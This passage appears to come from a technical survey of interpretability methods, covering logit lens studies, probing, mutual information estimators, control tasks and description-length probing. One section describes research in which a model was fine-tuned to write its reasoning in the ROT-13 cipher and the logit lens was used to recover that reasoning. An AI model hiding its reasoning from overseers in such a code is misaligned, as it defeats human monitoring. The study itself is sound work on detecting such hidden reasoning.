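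Qwen often answers "1", which suggests a simpler account in which the last layers raise "1" regardless of the word. On prompts where "1" is correct, the same effect would look like support for the correct answer, but the plot omits those prompts because the model usually gets them right. Showing suppression would require the correct count to rank above the other two in a middle layer and below them at the end.

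Datta and colleagues also ran activation patching. In Qwen2.5-3B, restoring one late attention head to its state from an undisturbed prompt made the correct answer less likely, by 10–15% on their scale. This is better evidence that some late components make the correct answer less likely. However, the patching used only prompts on which the model favored the correct count, whereas the lens plots used only failures. The head could routinely weaken whatever earlier layers promote, like the canceling heads that Janiak and colleagues found in a four-layer model. If so, it wouldn't explain why the models fail at counting.

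### Reasoning in a cipher

A lens is most useful when people can't read a model's text. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some researchers worry that future models will reason in a form that people can't follow. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (Fang and Marks, 2025) describes a test case in which DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B was fine-tuned to write its reasoning in ROT-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. The model still gave its final answers in English.

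The model correctly answered 72% of 50 questions that take several steps. For example, to name the capital of the home state of the first American woman in space, it had to identify Sally Ride, then California, then Sacramento. While the model was writing a word in cipher, the logit lens often showed the English word, most reliably around layer 58 of 80.

Fang and Marks then tried to recover whole passages of reasoning:

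1. Take the logit lens's top token at every position in layer 58, and drop repeated words.
2. Keep only the tokens whose logits exceed a threshold.
3. Have a small language model, Llama-8B, turn the resulting fragments into readable English.
4. Have a larger one, Llama-70B, compare the result with the real reasoning and grade the similarity from 0 to 10.

Layer 58 gave much better transcripts than layer 40. The threshold improved them further, but averaging over nine layers hardly helped. For a question about the US president in 1905, the raw fragments from layer 58 include "need find out where Roosevelt was born". The fragments from layer 40 are mostly noise, though they also include "Roosevelt".

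The small model in step 3 could account for part of the success. Given "president", "190", "Roosevelt" and "born", it can fill in New York and Albany from its training data. As a baseline, Fang and Marks graded pairs of transcripts from different questions. This shows how much similarity comes from the shared format, but it doesn't control for facts that the small model adds. The method also involved some supervision, since they picked layer 58 by comparing readings with the known English text.

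A second experiment compared hidden states directly, without using the vocabulary. The researchers recorded hidden states for the plain English name of a person or state, subtracted the average for random words, and measured how closely the hidden states during the encoded reasoning pointed in the same direction. The match was strongest where the cipher text discussed that person or state. This method worked best around layer 20, while the logit lens still did poorly at layer 40, so it could detect the concept many layers before the logit lens reliably could.

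Both results mean that the English and cipher versions of a concept have similar hidden states, which is some evidence that the model uses shared concepts rather than processing each language separately. But the fine-tuning may have favored this similarity. It adjusted a 70-billion-parameter model with small, low-rank updates, left the unembedding matrix unchanged, and used translations of the model's own English reasoning. As Fang and Marks acknowledge, the easiest solution may have been for the model to keep its existing computation and encode each word at the end. A model that developed a private code during reinforcement learning might have intermediate states much further from English.

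### Image patches as words

In models that accept images, researchers can also apply the logit lens to the vectors that represent image patches, which gives a ranking of words for each patch. Coloring each patch by its probability for "cat" produces a map of where the cat is, according to the lens.

*Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (Esmaeilkhani and Latecki, 2026) compared such maps with the true outlines of objects. The score is the area of overlap as a share of the total area covered by the map or the object. The table gives results on RefCOCO, a set of photographs with descriptions of particular objects.

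| Model | No further training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on the lens reading as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 59.4% | 61.2% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.2% | 65.1% | 71.2% |

For the last column, the training loss includes a term that rewards a high probability for "cat" in patches inside the cat's bounding box and a low one elsewhere. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki report that without this training, the maps often look sparse and confusing, especially on newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL. They attribute this to information about the image spreading from the patches to the text positions. Their scores don't fit this explanation well, because Qwen without this training did better than the older LLaVA. Drift is another possible cause. LatentLens recovered far more from image patches than the logit lens did, which suggests that much of the content is present but hard to find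 with the logit lens.

Training on the maps improved them, as expected, but it also improved the models' answers. On yes/no questions about whether an object is in the picture, Qwen's accuracy rose from 90.5% with ordinary fine-tuning to 93.9% with the extra term. When LLaVA was asked to point to the center of an object, its typical error fell from 13 pixels to 9.

Even so, the trained maps don't show which image patches the model uses when it answers. They come from the last layer, and a transformer doesn't use that layer's states at image positions to produce text. A sharp map shows only that a readout can locate the cat from those states. The improvement must come from changes in earlier layers, where attention can still pass information from the patches to the answer.

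### Similar states, different predictions

Some layer-by-layer studies compare hidden states directly, usually by cosine distance, instead of projecting them onto the vocabulary. Cosine distance is 0 when two vectors point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite. In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) compared this measure with the logit lens on words such as "bank" and "mouse". For each word, they compared its hidden states across sentences that use it in different senses. The table gives the typical cosine distance for words with unrelated meanings.

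| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

In all three models, the states moved apart and then partly came together again, while the KL divergence between the two next-token predictions kept growing. In GPT-2, the divergence averaged 2.1 in early layers, 10.7 in middle layers and 16.5 in late ones. The paper concludes that the late layers preserve the difference in meaning in a form that cosine distance largely misses.

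Two states can be close in cosine distance and still lead to very different predictions. For example, the states (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine distance of only 0.02, because the large first entry dominates it. But if the model has two tokens with unembedding vectors (0, 3) and (0, −3), and no normalization, that entry has no effect on the prediction. The first state gives the first token a probability of 99.8% and the second gives it 0.2%, a KL divergence of 8.6 bits. Conversely, the states (10, 1) and (−10, 1) point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine distance of 1.98, but lead to identical predictions.

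It is less clear whether the experiment shows this for word meanings. A state can't reflect later words, and in "The bank of the river was muddy" only "The" comes before "bank", so the state at "bank" can't reflect that the sentence is about a river. The study also pairs "I need a pen for writing" with "I need a pen for pigs", where the state at "pen" must be identical because the text up to that point is the same. In other pairs, earlier words do indicate the meaning, as in "The grizzly bear", but the averages include both kinds. In pairs like the one with "bank", the distance reflects the different words before "bank" rather than its two senses.

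Scott and colleagues checked whether word order alone could explain the distances by comparing sentences such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In Llama's late layers, the distance for a repeated word was 0.19, compared with 0.48 for the ambiguous words. Word order alone therefore can't explain the distances, though having entirely different words in front still could.

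The growing divergence has other possible causes. The researchers kept only pairs that led to clearly different predictions, so a large divergence at the end was partly built in. The low values in early layers may also reflect the logit lens being unreliable there. The researchers also used patching, which doesn't depend on the lens. When they swapped the two sentences' states in a late layer, about 95% of the top ten predicted tokens matched those of the sentence that supplied the state, compared with 23–34% for early layers in most cases. But after a late swap, few layers remain that could change the prediction. At the last layer, only the output step remains, so the match has to be complete for any two sentences.

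The calculated distances still hold, but cosine distance gives the most weight to the largest entries of a state, whether or not later layers respond to them. A small distance is therefore no evidence that a distinction has disappeared, and a large one is no evidence that the model uses it. Scott and colleagues leave open whether a linear probe could still tell the senses apart in late layers. Answering that would take a probe at each layer and sentences that make the meaning clear before the ambiguous word.

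## What mutual information says about a concept in a hidden state

Unlike cosine distance, mutual information counts any difference, however small, between hidden states that helps to identify a concept. This makes it the natural measure of whether information is present, but it also means that the exact value is at or near its maximum in most layers for almost any concept in a text.

### Defining the quantity

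For a concept C and the hidden state H_l at layer l, the definition of mutual information becomes

I(C; H_l) = H(C) − H(C | H_l)

where H( ) with brackets stands for entropy. To give this a value, one has to choose a collection of inputs, a rule for labeling them, a token position and a layer. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, start from a joint distribution over sentences, positions and labels. The model adds no randomness of its own, because the same sentence always produces the same vectors.

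The mutual information depends heavily on the collection of inputs. Suppose the state at "of" in "The Space Needle is in the city of" reflects only whether the landmark is a tower, and the concept is "place in the United States". In one collection, half of the landmarks are American, and 90% of the American ones are towers but only 10% of the others are. The state gives 0.53 bits about the concept. In another collection, towers are equally common in both groups, and the same layer of the same model gives 0 bits. In a third, only one landmark in ten is American, so even a state that identified the country perfectly would give 0.47 bits, which is the entropy of the concept.

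The maximum score also differs between real labels. In the data that Pimentel and colleagues used, the word classes (noun, verb and so on) have an entropy of 3.61 bits in English and 2.73 in Telugu, so a score of 2.7 bits would be nearly perfect in Telugu but mediocre in English.

The position sets a further limit, since the state at "Space" can't contain more information about the city than the words "The Space" do.

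### Why the format doesn't matter

Let g be any function of the hidden state, such as a later layer or a readout. Someone who learns both H_l and g(H_l) gets the same total information about C in either order:

I(C; H_l) + I(C; g(H_l) | H_l) = I(C; g(H_l)) + I(C; H_l | g(H_l))

A term such as I(C; g(H_l) | H_l) is the information that g(H_l) adds for someone who already knows H_l. Here it is zero, because that person could compute g(H_l) anyway. The last term can't be negative, so

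I(C; g(H_l)) ≤ I(C; H_l)

This is the data processing inequality. Processing a state can lose information about a concept but can't add any.

If g is invertible, one can also compute H_l from g(H_l). The last term is then zero as well, so the two amounts are equal. Rotating, shifting or stretching the states therefore leaves the mutual information unchanged. In the toy model with a rotated layer, the logit lens gave a wrong answer every time, but the state still contained all 1.58 bits about the token.

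*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives more extreme examples. An encrypted document has as much mutual information with its topic as the original, because the definition puts no limit on the work needed to decode it. If we gave each sentence its own integer, that integer would have the same mutual information with any linguistic property as the vectors from BERT, a model that produces a vector for each word using the whole sentence.

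The inequality also applies to the logit lens, since the lens's reading is a function of the hidden state. A reading can therefore contain at most as much information about a concept as the state does. The lens normalizes the state, which removes any information held only in the state's length, and keeping just the top token removes more.

### Pimentel's argument

Pimentel and colleagues used the data processing inequality to question whether probing can reveal anything about a model. Their argument has four steps:

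1. The amount a representation encodes about a property is the mutual information between the two.
2. The representation is a function of the sentence alone. It therefore can't contain more information about the property than the sentence does.
3. No two sentences have the same representation, so the representation determines the sentence.
4. The sentence is then a function of the representation, and can't contain more information about the property than the representation does.

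The sentence and its representation therefore contain exactly the same amount of information about the property. This is true of any property and any layer that gives each sentence a different state, so a perfect measurement would reflect the language rather than the model. Pimentel and colleagues call the search for syntax in these vectors "nonsensical" under this definition.

The argument for the uniqueness assumption is that there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, so two sentences are extremely unlikely to have exactly the same vector. But a trained model doesn't assign vectors at random, and it could conceivably learn to give two paraphrases the same state.

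### Do different prompts always give different states?

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in the kind of transformer that current language models use, two different inputs almost never give the same final hidden state at the last token. Injective means that different inputs always give different outputs. The proof assumes smooth components, random initial weights, and a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

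The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' states as a function of the model's weights. Because the model's components are smooth in a strong sense (real-analytic), this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume, much as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. The researchers rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different states, for instance with an attention head that copies the first token where they differ. Random initial weights therefore give the two prompts the same state with probability zero. This holds for all pairs at once because the number of prompts up to a given length is finite. It also holds after training, because a gradient step can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but can't flatten it into a set with no volume.

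Someone could still build an exception by hand, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding. Single components such as normalization also map different vectors to the same output. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) resolves the apparent contradiction by noting that models are invertible on the vectors that actual tokens produce, but not on arbitrary vectors.

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. Among 100,000 prompts, which form about 5 billion pairs, no two last-token states were within 0.000001 of each other at any layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two states were 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.129 in the middle layer.

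The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but computers store numbers with limited precision. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extended the theory to the last-token state at every layer and tested Llama 3 and Qwen models. He found no collisions at full precision or after rounding the states to 8 bits, but a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) describes a more systematic exception. If two prompts differ only in how often the last token repeats, their final states can move closer together as the prompts get longer, until they are identical at the computer's precision.

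To show that recovery is possible in practice, Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from left to right. At each position, it runs the model on candidate tokens and keeps the one whose hidden state matches. It recovered all 100 test prompts from GPT-2 Small, each 20 tokens long, in 28 seconds on average. The algorithm needs the hidden state at every position, and the researchers leave to future work an efficient method that uses only the last one.

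This decoder includes the model itself, up to the layer in question. Its success doesn't show that a linear probe, the logit lens or the model's later layers can extract the same information. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, the information isn't missing, and they consider this a sound basis for probing. But if information is present even when a probe can't find it, its presence alone tells us very little. If someone labels each prompt in a fixed collection by flipping a coin, the state determines the prompt and the prompt determines the label, so the state contains the full 1 bit of information about a meaningless label.

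### Objections and control functions

Hewitt and colleagues accept the mathematics but reject the definition in step 1. BERT does useful work by making properties easier to extract, just as decryption makes a document's topic easier to read. Mutual information doesn't measure this, so they conclude that probing should measure something else. This seems right, since we wouldn't judge a decryption program by whether its output contains more information than the encrypted file.

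Pimentel and colleagues propose comparing a representation with a control function, which deliberately removes part of it. If w(H_l) keeps only the identity of the word at that position, then

gain = I(C; H_l) − I(C; w(H_l))

measures what the context adds. They estimated this gain for BERT in eleven languages, using large probes to predict word classes. As controls they used fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector learned from text, and one-hot vectors, which only number the words. The table gives three of the languages, in bits.

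| Language | Entropy of word class | Remaining with BERT | Remaining with fastText | Remaining with one-hot | Gain over fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.15 | 0.27 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 | −0.13 |

BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages. The exact gain can't be negative, so the negative Turkish figure must reflect how well the probes learned. This also appears to affect the two controls, whose English figures differ by 0.25 bits even though both identify the word and so in theory contain the same information.

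A control function helps interpret a score, but Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't answer the original argument. With perfect probes, the gain would be the information that the rest of the sentence adds to the word, which is again a fact about the language. They suggest that future work define "ease of extraction". *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) keeps the idea of a baseline and adds a ceiling, which is how well one could predict the property from the full input.

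In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) later replaced mutual information with the information a learner gets after seeing a limited number of examples. Processing can increase this amount, and misleading data can make it negative. Suppose a learner wrongly expects two independent coins to match two-thirds of the time. Seeing one coin raises the learner's average surprise at the other from 1 bit to 1.08, so the information is about −0.08 bits. In their experiments, with very little training data, using BERT's vectors was worse than ignoring them. Usable information, covered in the next section, restricts the kind of decoder rather than the number of examples.

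### Why layer curves rise and fall

Published curves are rarely flat, although plots of the exact information about a concept should be nearly flat if that information barely changes with depth. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026), the accuracy of linear probes in six models starts at chance on the embeddings, peaks between 21% and 52% of the model's depth, and then declines. *How Much is Left?* (2026) trained probes to predict how many more tokens a model will write. Their error fell through the middle layers and then leveled off, though according to the paper, the location of such changes depends on the setup.

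These curves are consistent with the data processing inequality, which applies to a layer's states at all positions together. Chedid (2026) points out in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* that each layer computes its states only from the full set of states below it. The total information about the concept can therefore stay the same or fall, but a single position can gain information from other positions through attention.

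A small example shows the difference between the total mutual information, the amount at one position and the amount a readout recovers. It uses the earlier concept that is "yes" when two random signs, a and b, agree. The signs belong to the first two words of a three-word prompt, and the state at the last word has three entries. The last three columns of the table are in bits.

| Step | State at the last word | All positions | Last position | Linear probe at the last position |
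|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention copies both signs | (a, b, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| An MLP adds their product | (a, b, ab) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A later MLP removes the product | (a, b, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The total stays at 1 bit throughout. The last position gains its bit when attention copies the signs. The probe can do no better than give a probability of 50% on every prompt until the product has its own entry. Its score falls back to zero when the later MLP removes that entry, even though no information about the concept is lost.

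Chedid describes the same distinction in terms of prediction errors. Suppose two equally common contexts call for 90/10 and 10/90 predictions but lead to the same state. The best prediction from that state is 50/50, which loses 0.53 bits on average, and no readout can recover this loss. A readout that gives 60/40 loses another 0.03 bits, which a better readout could avoid. When a score improves from one layer to the next, either the position has gained information or the readout has become better at extracting it, and the scores alone don't show which.

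In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019), Voita, Sennrich and Titov estimated how much the hidden state at a word's position reveals about that word. They sorted 5 million states per layer into 10,000 clusters and calculated the mutual information between the word and its state's cluster. In a model trained to predict the next word, information about the current word fell with depth while information about the next word rose. In a model trained to fill in masked words, information about the current word fell and then recovered in the top two layers.

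Voita and colleagues note that such a recovery is impossible for a whole layer, and suggest that the extra information came from other positions. Clustering could also explain the recovery. A cluster label is a function of the state, so it can lose information that the state contains. If each state is unique, as Pimentel and colleagues assume, it identifies the word at every layer, and the exact information never fell. The curve would then measure how strongly the word's identity affects which cluster a state lands in, which may still be useful to know, rather than how much information is present.

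*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the estimated entropy of a state at one position rises with depth, and takes this as a sign that layers add context. A similar doubt applies to this interpretation. If each prompt already has its own state at the last position after the first layer, the exact entropy of that state equals the entropy of the prompts from that layer on. The increase must then come from what the paper's compressed codes capture.

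A falling curve can also mix several kinds of information. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that a word's identity becomes harder to decode in later layers, while its inflection, such as past tense, remains easy to decode. The first trend affects the curve for any concept that one can partly guess from the word alone. To separate what a layer adds from what the word alone reveals, Hewitt and colleagues gave a linear probe both the layer's state and the word's input vector, then subtracted the score of a probe that had only the input vector. The resulting score doesn't fall just because the layer stops repeating information that the input vector already provides.

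This correction largely removed the decline in context-dependent word-class information through the later layers of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. In ELMo, an older model with two layers above its word vectors, the usual comparison gave 0.20 bits for the lower layer and 0.16 for the upper one. The corrected figures were 0.22 and 0.20. The correction didn't change RoBERTa's curves for sentiment or the names of people and places, so it doesn't explain every decline.

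A more flexible decoder can remove the differences between layers. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, trained a small network to compare two pairs of vectors, then trained maps to find the intermediate results in its hidden states. With linear maps, success dropped sharply in the third layer for two of the algorithms they tested, while nonlinear maps were close to perfect in every layer. But similar nonlinear maps also succeeded on language models with random weights, which can't do the task, so a decoder flexible enough to work regardless of how information is encoded may be doing the computation itself.

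### Concepts that don't come from the text

In all these cases, the model gets its information about the concept from the text, but in concept injection, a researcher adds it directly to a hidden state. Suppose the researcher flips a coin before each run and, if it lands heads, adds a vector for "ocean" to a hidden state at layer 15. The concept here is whether the injection took place. The prompt and the layers below 15 contain no information about the coin, but at layer 15 the mutual information can rise from 0 bits to 1.

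This doesn't violate the data processing inequality either, because the coin is a new input. From layer 15 on, the inequality applies again, so the total information about the coin over all positions can't rise unless the researcher injects the vector again, though attention can carry the information to later positions. If the injection leads the model to write "waves", the text for the next step includes that word and so contains information about the coin.

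The sentence contains nothing about the injection, so Pimentel's argument that a state contains only what the sentence contains doesn't apply here. But the exact mutual information is a poor measure of how strong the injection was. Even a tiny added vector would almost never turn one prompt's state into exactly the state of another, so the states at layer 15 would probably contain the full bit even if the vector were too weak to change any of the output.

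## Estimating concept information from limited data

The exact mutual information between a concept and a hidden state depends on how likely each value of the concept is for every possible state. Researchers have only a sample of prompts, and almost every prompt produces a different state. If the labels are coin flips, as in the previous section, counting how often each state occurs with each label across 1,000 prompts gives an estimate of the full 1 bit, because each state occurs once, with one label. The states would not help predict new coin flips on new prompts.

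Grouping similar states still leaves too few prompts in each group. Splitting each of 4,096 entries into "high" and "low" gives 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ groups, so nearly every group would contain one prompt or none. Practical methods therefore look only for certain kinds of pattern, and their results depend on that choice as well as on the number of prompts.

### A lower bound from a probe

The usual method is to train a probe on some prompts and calculate its cross-entropy loss on others. This loss is the average surprise, in bits, of the correct label under the probe's probabilities. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, break it down as

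loss = H(C) − I(C; H_l) + D(true‖probe)

The last term is the average KL divergence of the probe's probabilities from the true ones. It can't be negative, so

I(C; H_l) ≥ H(C) − loss

If the concept has an entropy of 1 bit and the probe's held-out loss is 0.6 bits, the state contains at least 0.4 bits about the concept. The other 0.6 bits may be absent from the state, or present in a form the probe missed.

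Overconfidence lowers the bound. The earlier readout is right 90% of the time on a balanced yes/no concept. If it always gives its answer a probability of 90%, the bound is the full 0.53 bits. If it gives the same answers a probability of 99%, its loss rises from 0.47 to 0.68 bits and the bound falls to 0.32. At 99.9%, the bound is almost zero. Recalibrating the probabilities on a separate set of prompts prevents most of this drop.

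Held-out prompts are essential because a large enough probe can memorize the 1,000 coin flips and reach a training loss of zero. The test set also adds some error, because the bound depends on the average loss over all prompts and the test set is only a sample of them. If the losses on individual prompts have a standard deviation of 0.8 bits, a test set of 100 prompts gives a standard error of 0.08 bits, so a true value of 0.3 bits could easily be measured as 0.4. Most software reports the loss in nats, and dividing by ln 2 (about 0.69) converts them to bits.

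### Neural and nearest-neighbor estimators

Other estimators compare two vectors directly, which is useful when the concept is too complex for a short list of labels. MINE (Mutual Information Neural Estimation) trains a network T to give high scores to real pairs of vectors and low scores to shuffled pairs. It uses the inequality

I(X;Y) ≥ average of T over real pairs − ln(average of e^T over shuffled pairs)

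where the result is in nats. The exponential makes this hard to estimate, because very rare pairs can dominate the second average. Suppose one shuffled pair in a million gets a score of 20 and all others get 0. The true average of e^T is about 486, but a sample of 10,000 pairs will probably miss the rare one and give an average of 1. The estimate is then 6.2 nats too high.

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that no estimator can fully avoid this kind of problem. If a method gives a lower bound that holds with 99% probability for any distribution, the bound it gives from N samples will almost always be at most 2 ln N + 5 nats, or about 27 bits for 1,000 samples. The proof uses the fact that a sample can't rule out a fairly small set of outcomes. For example, a source with five million equally likely outcomes would usually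 give 1,000 draws with no repeats, just as a source with unlimited outcomes might. The smaller source's entropy is only 22 bits, so no method can guarantee more than that from such a sample. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) describes the necessary sample size as exponential in the mutual information, so each additional bit doubles it.

McAllester and Stratos also tested several estimators on pairs of 128-dimensional vectors with known mutual information. Each estimator was trained for 3,000 steps on 128 new pairs per step, with settings tuned to bring its estimate as close as possible to the true value. Values in the table are in nats.

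| True value | MINE | CPC | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 18.4 | 9.4 | 4.8 | 18.4 |
| 106.3 | 34.6 | 4.9 | 104.2 |

CPC (contrastive predictive coding) learns to pick a vector's real partner out of a batch, so its estimate can't exceed the logarithm of the batch size, here ln 128 or 4.85. The last column shows McAllester and Stratos's own method, which fits one probability model to X alone and another to X given Y, then subtracts the second loss from the first. It is far more accurate here, but its estimate isn't guaranteed to be an upper or a lower bound, because either model can fit badly. It gave 55 bits on translated sentence pairs and −2.6 on shuffled pairs, where the true value is zero.

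A probe's bound is also a difference of entropies, but H(C) is easy to estimate for a concept with only a few possible labels. The main source of error is therefore the probe, and a poor probe can only lower the result. The limit of 2 ln N + 5 nats hardly matters here, because a concept with nine values has at most 3.17 bits of entropy and the limit is already 18.5 bits at 50 samples, the fewest the theorem covers.

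Hou and Sachan (2021), in *Bird's Eye*, used a MINE-style estimator to measure how much information BERT's vectors carry about a sentence's grammatical structure. They converted each sentence's syntax tree into vectors and scaled the information estimate between two controls, one using random vectors and the other using the tree vectors plus a little noise. They computed the estimate on the training data, arguing that their network was too simple to need a separate test set. This is risky because a network can memorize which pairs are real. The random control scored below a thousandth of the maximum, which is reassuring, but shuffling BERT's own vectors between sentences would have been a closer test.

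Nearest-neighbor estimators use the distances between samples instead of training a model, but in high dimensions, irrelevant entries can hide the relevant one. For example, a state might have one entry that is +1 or −1 depending on the concept and 4,095 entries that are standard normal noise. The noise contributes about 8,190 to the squared distance between two states, with a standard deviation of 181, while a difference in the concept adds 4. The nearest neighbor of a "yes" state is therefore almost as likely to be a "no" state as another "yes" state. A linear probe could learn to use the one relevant entry.

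### Count tables and shuffled labels

If a readout gives a single answer for each prompt, one can count how often each answer occurs with each value of the concept and compute the mutual information from the table. The concept-injection experiment in the next section produces a table of this kind. With few samples, chance differences between cells look like information. If the concept and the answers are unrelated, the average excess is approximately

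bias ≈ (rows − 1)(columns − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

For a 9 by 9 table of 90 answers, the formula gives an excess of 64 / (180 · 0.693), or about 0.51 bits. With 900 answers, the excess is about 0.05 bits. The formula assumes that most cells have several counts. The table of 90 answers has only about one per cell, and its real excess is closer to 0.6 bits.

A permutation baseline measures the excess without a formula. The researcher shuffles the labels to break any link between them and the states, then repeats the whole calculation, typically for about 1,000 shuffles. If the real table gives 0.7 bits and 200 of the 1,000 shuffled tables give at least as much, the result is not evidence of a link. Subtracting the shuffled average can overcorrect when the link is strong. If all 90 answers are correct, with ten for each concept, the table correctly gives 3.17 bits, and subtracting a shuffled average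 of 0.6 bits would make the estimate too low.

Each shuffled run should repeat every choice that affected the result. If a researcher trained probes on 32 layers and reported the best one, each shuffled run must also retrain 32 probes and keep the best. The shuffling should also preserve patterns that aren't of interest. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Patches from early positions succeed more often, so a probe can score well just by detecting the position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases. Their probability of ranking a random success above a random failure was higher by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen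 2.5 7B.

### Usable information

A probe's score is a lower bound on the mutual information, but it also estimates something more specific. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define the information that a family of decoders V can extract as

I_V(H_l → C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C | H_l)

Here H_V(C | H_l) is the lowest average loss that any decoder in V can reach with the state, and H_V(C) is the lowest that any can reach without it. If V contains every possible function, the difference H_V(C) − H_V(C | H_l) is the mutual information. If V contains only linear probes, the difference is the information a linear probe can use.

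Usable information is never negative if the decoders can ignore the state, and it is zero when the concept and the state are independent. Unlike mutual information, it can increase when a later layer processes the state, and it can differ between predicting C from H_l and predicting H_l from C. It is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues show that for a decoder family of limited complexity, the estimation error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so using four times as many prompts halves the error.

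A linear probe can miss all of the information a state contains about a concept, as XOR ("exclusive or") shows. XOR reverses the answers in the earlier example of two random signs, a and b, so the concept is "yes" when they differ. The state still contains the full 1 bit about the concept. A linear probe computes a score w₁a + w₂b + c and converts it into a probability. The scores of the two "yes" states, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), average c because the weights cancel. The same is true of the two "no" states. Since the loss is a convex function of the score, spreading the scores around c can't lower the average loss. The best linear probe therefore sets both weights to zero and gives every state a probability of 50%. Its loss is 1 bit, so its usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. A small nonlinear network can extract the full bit.

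The exact definition of the family matters. A straight line can separate (1, 1) from the other three states, which gives a rule that outputs "no" for that state and "yes" for the rest. This rule is right 75% of the time, and a count table of its outputs gives 0.31 bits. The linear probe's probabilities can't reproduce this rule, because a linear score can't be the same for three of the states and different for the fourth.

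A larger family of decoders can extract more information, but it needs more data. Suppose a state has 4,096 random signs and the family includes the XOR of every pair, which is about 8.4 million decoders. With 20 prompts, about eight of these pairs would match all the labels by chance. With 40 prompts, a chance match is very unlikely.

### Control tasks and description length

Probes can also succeed by memorizing. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposed a way to check for this when probes predict word labels such as noun and verb. In a control task, each word gets a random label that stays the same in every sentence, so a probe can learn the labels only by memorizing them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than multilayer probes with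 similar accuracy on the real task.

Control tasks have their own problems. Pimentel and colleagues object that "love" would always have the same label in a control task, whereas in real text it can be a noun or a verb. For words outside the training set, the best strategy is to guess the most frequent label, so the task is quite unlike real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its probe reached 74% on the control, only about 20 points below its accuracy on real word classes, although another test had suggested that this probe learned little by itself. It considers the explanation that the representation may help with the control task too. In terms of mutual information, a state that identifies a word also contains that word's random label.

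Zhu and Rudzicz argue that selectivity has nearly the same error as Pimentel's gain over a control function if both use cross-entropy. They compared the original criteria on more than 10,000 probe settings and report high agreement, but the rank correlations were only 0.09 to 0.16. Correlations between accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same criterion were no higher, but 0.09 to 0.16 is still too low to expect both criteria to pick the same probe.

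Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead measure how much work it takes to learn the labels. Imagine a sender who has the hidden states and the labels, and a receiver who has only the states. The question is how many bits the sender needs to transmit all the labels. In the online version, this works as follows:

1. Send the labels of the first 0.1% of the data without any model, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels.
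2. Let both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Use the probe's probabilities to encode the next block, so that well-predicted labels take few bits.
4. Retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat, roughly doubling the data each time.

If the probe learns the pattern early, the total code length is small. Another version uses a probe with uncertain weights and adds the number of bits needed to describe those weights to the number needed for the labels. The table compares accuracy with online code length, in thousands of bits, for word classes and control labels in ELMo.

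| Layer | Accuracy, word classes | Accuracy, control | Code length, word classes | Code length, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, which has no context, the probe is more accurate on random labels than on real ones, but the random labels take 75% more bits to encode. The probe is almost equally accurate on word classes at layers 1 and 2, but the code is 20% longer at layer 2. Code length can therefore show differences in how easily a probe learns a concept even when accuracy doesn't. On average, the code length can't fall below the uncertainty about the label that remains once the state is known, so the mutual information also limits the savings.

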